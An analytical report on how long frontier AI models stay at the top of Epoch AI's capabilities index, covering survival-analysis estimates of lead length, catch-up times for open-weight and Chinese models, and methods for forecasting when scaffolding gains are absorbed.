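Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index by mid-November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates their releases to 9 and 17 November. Fable 5's lead therefore lasted between 84 and 153 days. GPT-6 Astra was already setting records in September, so it probably ended that lead after about 84 days. If the lead lasted more than 104 days, it was the longest since GPT-4's. If GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Fable 5.2, Fable 5.2 led for eight days.

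OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the time between March 2023 and September 2026, although each version led only briefly. In eight of the table's 17 changes of leader, OpenAI replaced its own model. Its longest unbroken lead after GPT-4 lasted 216 days, from o3 to GPT-5 Pro, while Google's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days.

### Small margins

Some models lost the lead by less than the index's margin of error, which is usually two or three points either way. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points. The order can also change later. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 to 160. In Epoch AI's July analysis GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, with 161.29 (plausible range 158.4 to 170.3) against 161.00 (158.2 to 169.2). By September Fable 5 had regained the lead.

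The models hadn't changed, but Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can shift a model's score even when its own results stay the same. In November it adopted a new statistical method that allows direct comparisons between models. This should help, because overlapping ranges don't by themselves show that two models are equally good.

Leads are much longer if a model must beat the leader by at least two points to replace it. Under this rule, GPT-4 leads for 426 days by the September scores, and only nine models follow it, with a median lead of 103 days instead of 49. The rule is crude, and GPT-5.2 Pro passes it by a hundredth of a point. Epoch AI expects that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several leads "moderately".

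Five of the leaders are "pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer and may not count as bare models. Without them, o3 leads for 113 days and GPT-5 for 103, but the median lead stays at 49 days.

### Frequent releases

Leads can also get shorter when the speed of progress stays the same. If the best score rises by 14 points a year and each new leader adds four points, the average lead lasts about 104 days. If developers instead release every two-point improvement, the average falls to about 52 days.

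Since reasoning models arrived, the top score has risen at a nearly constant rate, by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 and 14.9 between GPT-5 and Fable 5. But the average time a model stayed on top fell from 66 days in the first period to 44 in the second, because developers released smaller improvements more often. The average gain over the previous leader shrank from 2.7 points to 1.8.

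Rivals released many models in 2023, but GPT-4 kept its lead for a long time because it started far ahead of them. Google's PaLM 2 scored 11 points lower than GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 7 points lower.

### Release dates and unreleased models

The index counts from a model's release, but the capability sometimes exists earlier. OpenAI launched o1 on 5 December 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December, but didn't release o3 until April 2025. If the announced version was as good as the released one, counting from announcement dates would cut o1's lead from over three months to 15 days and extend o3's to 172 days, the longest since GPT-4's.

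Customers can't always use a model after its release. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release because there was a way to get around its safeguards. Fable 5's lead in the table includes the time it was unavailable.

The choice of dates may also affect the latest results on another index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead there from Claude Opus 5.5 in late October 2026, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 then passed it. Carbon thus led for about two weeks. But TecAdmin dates Carbon's release to 10 November, the day after Fable 5.2's. If that date is right, counting from release dates would give Carbon no lead.

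Neither ranking includes developers' best internal models. A company may have built a better model than its public one months before outsiders find out, so the measured leads are a better guide to how long a model was the best on the market than to how long it was the best in existence.

### Counting leads that haven't ended

The current leader is still on top, so only the minimum length of its lead is known. Counting that lead as finished understates its length. Leaving it out also distorts the average, because a long lead is more likely than a short one to be in progress on any given day.

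Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use survival analysis, which keeps the unfinished cases and counts each one for as long as it has been observed. The most common version is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For each length t at which at least one lead ended, let n be the number of leads known to have lasted at least t days, and d the number that ended at exactly t. The estimated share of leads that last longer than t is

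S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) for every such length up to t.

By 31 May 2026, six of the seven leaders from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro had lost the lead, and GPT-5.5 Pro had held it for 38 days.

| Days | Event | Leads lasting at least this long (n) | Share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Gemini 3 Pro overtaken | 7 | 86% |
| 28 | GPT-5.3 Codex overtaken | 6 | 71% |
| 38 | GPT-5.5 Pro still ahead | 5 | 71% |
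| 42 | GPT-5 Pro overtaken | 4 | 54% |
| 49 | GPT-5.4 Pro overtaken | 3 | 36% |
| 56 | GPT-5.2 Pro overtaken | 2 | 18% |
| 61 | GPT-5 overtaken | 1 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 Pro counts towards n up to day 38 and then drops out without lowering the share. The estimated median is 49 days, when the share first falls below half. Treating GPT-5.5 Pro's lead as finished would have given 42 days, and leaving it out would have given 45.5. Its lead eventually lasted 47 days, which made the true median 47. Because only one lead was unfinished, the choice of method makes little difference here.

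The estimated median lead for the 17 leaders after GPT-4 is 49 days, and about 18% of leads last more than 90 days. These estimates include Fable 5's lead, which was unfinished at 84 days. The figures are rough because the sample is small. The method also assumes that all the leads come from the same distribution, which is doubtful because developers have been changing how often they release models. Using these figures to predict how long a new leader will last requires further assumptions.

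### The acceleration of 2024

The top score began to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April and puts the increase in speed at 90%. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that the score rose about 8.2 points a year before the change and 15.5 after. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

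The obvious explanation is the training that taught models to reason before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well they predicted the rest. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, fit best on the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. To check that frequent releases weren't producing the effect, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with scores interpolated for each day between releases, and its main conclusions held.

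Scores from the period when developers were releasing models both with and without reasoning training support the same conclusion. The first reasoning model in the table, o1-mini, came out less than three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and beat it by 6.6 points, more than models without reasoning training gained in a typical year. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's best model without reasoning training, came out in February 2025 and scored five points below the two-month-old o1. In Epoch AI's September data, the best reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and the best other models by 6.

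One objection is that the steeper line starts in April 2024, five months before o1-preview and o1-mini. The method may explain this gap. A fit that uses two straight lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump in September, so it may have to start the steeper line too early. The jump in the April 2026 report makes this plausible.

The effect of reasoning training is harder to separate from that of other changes, because developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and to spend more computation on each answer. The index takes each model's best score at any price, so some of the acceleration may come from paying for longer answers. Several other accelerating curves also fit the data well, so the speed-up could have been gradual, with no single cause.

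WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, which is unlike the tasks developers have concentrated on. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy. This contrast fits the idea that reasoning training caused the acceleration, but it also suggests that progress may not have sped up much in other areas. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change.

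A second acceleration may be under way in non-public models. METR studied Anthropic's internal models and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems doing AI research. He adds that, judging by public models alone, one could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. The steady 15 points a year in the table is consistent with that.

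### How long followers take to catch up

A model can lose the lead in weeks while most developers still can't match its capabilities. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The average capability gap in the 2026 period was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

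Epoch AI used a generous rule to estimate the four-month lag. It resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Even that may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

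Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, according to another Epoch AI analysis. The next table updates this comparison with the September 2026 scores. For each leader from o1 to GPT-5.4 Pro, it lists the first Chinese model to score at least as high.

| Leader | Days in the lead | First Chinese model to match it | Catch-up time in months |
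|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 104 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 55 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 58 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 42 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 56 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 28 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
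| GPT-5.4 Pro | 49 | none by 1 September 2026 | over 5.9 |

Counting GPT-5.4 Pro's level as unfinished, the median is again about seven months, more than four times the median lead. Kimi K3 came out five months after GPT-5.3 Codex and beat it by a point, which shortened the lag, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

The strongest open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese, so the open-weight and Chinese groups overlap. Much of the difference between four months and seven probably comes from the counting rule. Under the stricter rule, open-weight models were six months behind, close to the figure for Chinese models.

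## Forecasting how long a level will last

Average durations are only a starting point for forecasting how long a particular result will stay state of the art. That should also depend on how far ahead the result is and how fast other systems are improving. Forecasters can estimate how long it will last from index scores, the computing power a scaffold saves, or trends on a single benchmark. All three approaches have now been tested against what happened.

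### Dividing the lead by the speed of progress

The simplest forecast divides a model's lead over its predecessor by the speed at which the top score rises. In Epoch AI's July 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9, a difference of 3.4 points. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so the forecast is

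3.4 / 14 × 365 ≈ 88 days.

By the September scores, Claude Fable 5 ended GPT-5.5 Pro's lead after 47 days. Much of the error comes from counting from too late a date. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April, GPT-5.4 Pro was already 49 days old, and other developers had been improving their models in the meantime. Counting 88 days from GPT-5.4 Pro's release on 5 March gives 1 June, which is 39 days into GPT-5.5 Pro's lead. The lead lasted another eight days because the next model good enough to take it, Fable 5, came out on 9 June.

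That result is partly luck. The table applies three rules to the 11 leaders from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, using the September scores, in which GPT-5.5 Pro's margin is 3.2 points.

| Rule | Forecast for GPT-5.5 Pro | Average error over 11 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Margin divided by speed | 82 days | 26 days |
| The same, counted from the previous leader's release | 33 days | 28 days |
| Median of all earlier leads since GPT-4's | 49 days | 20 days |

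The median of earlier leads did best, even though it ignores the new model's score. It also had the hardest test, because it used only leads that had already ended, while the other two rules used a speed that nobody knew in 2024. Apart from o1, which had both the biggest margin and the longest lead, a leader's margin does not correlate with how long its lead lasted. The margin depends on how good the previous leader was, while the length of the lead depends on the next leader. Dividing by speed works for the average lead, but not for a single model's.

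Uncertainty in the scores makes this worse. The index's usual margin of error of two or three points equals 52 to 78 days of progress, about as long as the whole forecast. It is also uncertain how long the lead lasted. In the July data, Fable 5 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, so GPT-5.5 Pro's lead hadn't ended in June. Later that month, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Fable 5 on the index. If GPT-5.6 Sol had also passed GPT-5.5 Pro, the lead lasted 77 days and the original forecast was off by only 11 days. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol was behind both models again.

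A more recent case has the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in mid-September and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. A two-point margin gives a forecast of 52 days, but the scores are rounded, so the true margin could be one to three points and the forecast 26 to 78 days. GPT-6 Astra seems to have led for about ten weeks, until the November releases.

A prediction interval represents the uncertainty better. To calculate one, Epoch AI refits its trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the typical scatter of leading models around the line. For a new frontier model released on 1 January 2027, the central estimate is a score of 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. A leader with a score of 170 would have about even odds of staying ahead of such a model, and one with a score of 166 would have little chance. The interval doesn't account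 for whether anyone will release a model that day.

### Turning a scaffold's gain into time

The index has no separate entry for a scaffold, so forecasting absorption time takes a different unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. It compares an improvement made after training with the extra training compute that would have had the same effect:

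1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its score.
2. Add the scaffold or other enhancement, and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would be needed to reach the new score without the enhancement.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each school maths problem, and a second model, trained as a checker, picked the best. This beat a version with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 26, though each answer cost about 200 times as much to produce. On the same measure, Davidson and colleagues put the gain from chain-of-thought prompting at more than 9 on many benchmarks, and the gain from LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions, at more than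 10 on a programming test. Most of the enhancements they studied had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20.

A gain in compute can be turned into a time because training compute and the efficiency of its use both grow at roughly known rates. Their product is called effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, bare models make up a gain G after

t = ln(G) / ln(g) years.

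Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, according to both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of software progress, all around three- or fourfold a year. At that rate, developers need only a third or a quarter as much compute each year to reach the same capability. Multiplying fivefold growth in compute by threefold growth in efficiency gives g = 15. A fivefold gain then lasts ln(5) / ln(15) = 0.59 years, or about 7 months, and a 20-fold gain lasts about 13 months.

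More recent estimates of software progress are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times.

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to make up a gain of 5 | Time to make up a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 8.4 months | 15.6 months |
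| 3× | 15× | 7.1 months | 13.3 months |
| 10× | 50× | 4.9 months | 9.2 months |
| 50× | 250× | 3.5 months | 6.5 months |

Because the formula uses logarithms, large differences in its inputs change the forecast fairly little. Estimates of software progress that differ 25-fold produce forecasts that differ by a factor of only 2.4. But uncertainty about both the gain and the growth rate still leaves a range of 3.5 to 16 months.

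The growth rate is uncertain mainly because few leading developers disclose their training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared individual models that had reached the same capability at different dates and found that the compute required fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an even higher overall estimate. The essay measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach an existing level falls, so its rate is better suited to forecasting how soon followers will catch up than how soon the next leading model will match a scaffold.

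The two parts of g may also be linked. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both improve efficiency more in larger training runs. In one comparison, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as compute increased 30-fold. If this is right, software progress would slow whenever compute growth did, and the formula would underestimate how long a level lasts.

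The gain is often harder to estimate than the growth rate. Google's Minerva combined fine-tuning on scientific papers with majority voting. By a rough extrapolation, its gain was 12 on one set of science questions and 1.2 million on a benchmark of competition mathematics. If g is 15, a gain of 12 lasts 11 months and a gain of 1.2 million lasts over five years. Davidson and colleagues found some of these figures implausible. A gain can also be huge only because bigger models barely improve on the test. If a scaffold lets a model do something that no bare model can do, such as browse the web, the compute-equivalent gain has no meaning.

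The formula also doesn't account for developers training directly for what the scaffold does. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning needed for an enhancement typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, so a developer with suitable data needn't wait for effective compute to grow. In such cases the formula's estimate is closer to an upper limit on how long the level will last. It is less useful as a limit when ordinary progress doesn't carry over to the task. For example, GPT-5.5 without a scaffold still couldn't match the results that MAI-DxO's diagnostic panel had achieved with o3 ten months earlier.

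With g at 50, the forecast for compute-equivalent gains of 5 to 20 is five to nine months. The absorption times of Medprompt (nine and a half months), Symbolica's ARC-AGI-3 scaffold (five months) and the Olympiad loop (seven to twelve months) roughly match that forecast. Poetiq's loop was absorbed faster, in two months or less. This is a weak test because nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain of any of the four.

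### Forecasting the scaffold and the model separately

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) made separate forecasts for lightly and heavily scaffolded systems. In February 2025, it predicted that by January 2026 a model in a simple scaffold would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified and the best scaffolded system would solve 87%.

Their method has two steps. It first predicts a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A straight line relates release date to rating, using only models that were the best available when they came out. An S-shaped curve then relates rating to benchmark score, using all the models with data:

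rating = a · date + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c · rating + d)).

Together, the two equations imply that the log-odds of success rise at a constant rate over time. Using chat ratings as an intermediate step helps because many more models have a chat rating than a score on any particular agent benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues tested six versions of the method on 38 older models and six other benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each version to all the earlier groups. Predicting a chat rating from the date, and then a score from the rating, gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models. Predicting the score directly from the date gave 12.5. A version that replaced the chat rating with a combined benchmark score did slightly better, at 8.2, but needed data that many leading models lacked. Some test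 periods were only two months long, so the results don't show how the method would perform over a year.

The lower forecast used results from 17 models run in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages per task. The higher forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. The choice of scaffold already made a large difference, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

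| | Forecast for January 2026 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 74–77% | 20–23 points too low |
| Best system | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |

The 80.9% is Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.5. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists it as the highest in December, and it was still the record in February. The other results come from mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5.

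The lower forecast was much less accurate, especially on timing. Pimpale and colleagues expected the simple scaffold to reach 90% around January 2028. A straight line between that point and the 54% forecast reaches 77% in about January 2027, roughly a year too late. The same calculation for the best systems gives 80.9% in around October 2025. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, so the higher forecast was less than two months early.

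Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because almost all their data predated reasoning models. Chat ratings may also have been a poor predictor of bug-fixing, because training a model to act as a programmer improves its bug-fixing more than its chat rating. The simple scaffolds also weren't identical, so mini-SWE-agent may have got better results from its models than a scaffold with a 50-message limit would have.

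But the two forecasts failed most clearly on the gap between them. The best public scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 1.2 log-odds over its score in the simple scaffold. The forecasts implied that this advantage would grow to 1.7 by January 2026, but it shrank to about 0.25. The method fitted one curve to each kind of system and extended both, so it could not allow for models absorbing the gains from scaffolding.

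The higher forecast was accurate partly by luck. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect system would score 100%, but faulty tests limit an honest solver to about 84%. Scaling the forecast down to that maximum lowers it from 87% to 73%, well below the actual record. They underestimated progress and didn't know about the faulty tests, and these two errors largely cancelled out in the higher forecast.

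### Counting the same gain twice

Extending the trend in bare models' scores and then adding the full gain from today's scaffold counts part of that gain twice. The past scores already include what models learned to do without scaffolds, so extending the trend assumes that models will keep absorbing scaffolding gains.

Suppose a bare model solves half the tasks on a benchmark today, and bare models have been improving by 1.0 in log-odds a year. A scaffold adds 0.8. Part of next year's improvement will come from training models to do half of what this scaffold does.

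| | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model today | 0.0 | 50% |
| Today's model in the scaffold | 0.8 | 69% |
| Bare model next year | 1.0 | 73% |
| Next year's model, if the scaffold still added 0.8 | 1.8 | 86% |
| Next year's model, with half the scaffold absorbed | 1.4 | 80% |

The 86% forecast is too high by 0.4 in log-odds, or about five months of progress. It would be right if engineers invented something new during the year that added another 0.4. A forecaster who expects such inventions can include their expected gain, but should base the estimate on how much scaffolds add to the newest models.

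SWE-bench Verified shows how large the error can be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.2 in log-odds from the best public scaffold. A forecaster who knew in advance that Opus 4.5 would score 76.8% in a simple scaffold, and who added the same gain, would have predicted 92% for the best system. The record was 80.9%. Faulty tests explain part of the difference, but the old gain would have been a poor predictor even without them.

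The same mistake is possible with effective compute. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold software progress already includes post-training, where absorption happens. Multiplying that estimate by another 5 a year for better scaffolds would raise g from 50 to 250 and cut the forecast for a 20-fold gain from 9.2 months to 6.5.

Forecasts based on METR's time horizon, which measures task length, need the same care. Epoch AI notes that when it launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. METR tests models inside scaffolds, so its trend already includes past improvements in those scaffolds and any scaffolding gains the models have absorbed. Adding another 50% for better scaffolds, equal to about two and a half months of progress, would be justified only if some other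 scaffold did better than METR's on the same models. When METR tried Claude Code and Codex, neither clearly did, so the best addition for those products is close to zero.

Absorption also makes the trend less certain to continue. If some of METR's past doublings came from training models to do what scaffolds had done, future doublings may depend on engineers continuing to find useful things for models to learn. The trend line can't show how much of the growth came from such training.

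### Why durations may get shorter or longer

AI systems that help with AI research could shorten all three durations. METR estimates the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. At OpenAI, people working on Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later, according to Epoch AI.

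If research went twice as fast, software progress might rise from 10-fold to 100-fold a year, because two years' progress would fit into one. A 20-fold gain would then last 5.8 months instead of 9.2. The time would fall by less than half because training compute would still grow at its old rate. Epoch AI argues in another report that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could still hold back millions of automated researchers. Some improvements also can't be tested properly without large training runs.

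Compute could also become a constraint. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Developers can increase training compute faster than the chip supply grows for a while, by running training for longer or using a larger share of the chips, but not indefinitely. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year and software progress continued at tenfold a year, a 20-fold gain would last 11 months. If software progress also slowed to threefold a year, as it might if it depends on scale, the gain would last 18 months.

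Regulation can lengthen a lead without affecting research. Mowshowitz reported that Fable 5 was forcibly withdrawn. Judging by the September scores, this made GPT-5.5 Pro the best model available to customers again, although it was no longer the best one released. A fixed waiting period before every release would lengthen the lead under way when the rule took effect, but later leads would stay about the same because every model would be delayed equally. A limit on how often companies may release models would lengthen all leads.

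A plateau in capabilities would have the biggest effect. The argument for expecting one is that many kinds of growth follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Early data can't distinguish an S-curve from an exponential, and METR's time horizons could in principle fit either. Epoch AI's trend for the index, fitted to leaders released up to 9 June 2026, predicted that a leading model would score about 165 at the beginning of September, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Public models therefore showed no sign of a plateau or a sudden acceleration by then, though one model's score isn't enough to rule out a modest change in speed.

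Scores on a single benchmark can level off while capabilities keep rising, so a long-standing perfect score is no sign of a general plateau.

### Making a forecast

A forecaster can combine these methods in five steps:

1. State the test, the score and any cost limit, and choose between time at the top, absorption time and catch-up time.
2. Look up how long similar levels have lasted.
3. Measure the speed of the relevant group on that test in log-odds. For absorption, this means bare models. Allow for faulty questions, and don't add a scaffold's gain to the speed.
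4. Divide the gap by a low, a middle and a high estimate of the speed, then allow for the wait until the next release.
5. Widen the range if a developer is training for the same behaviour, or if the trend is short.

Suppose a verification loop raises the best bare model from 60% to 75% on a sound benchmark, a gap of 0.69 in log-odds. Bare models have been improving by 1.0 log-odds a year, and rates of 0.6 to 1.5 seem plausible. Dividing the gap by these rates gives a central estimate of 8 months for bare models to catch up, with a range of 5.5 to 14. The next release may take up to seven more weeks, so a reasonable forecast is 5 to 16 months, most likely 9. If a developer has announced that it is training a model to do what the loop does, the lower end should drop to a few weeks, given what happened to Poetiq's record.

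Past leads are the better guide to how long a model will stay at the top of the index. At least 14 of the 17 leads after GPT-4's lasted between 23 and 96 days, with a median of 49. If GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on its release on 17 November 2026, a forecast made that day would put the end of its lead between 10 December and 21 February, with even odds that it ends by 5 January.
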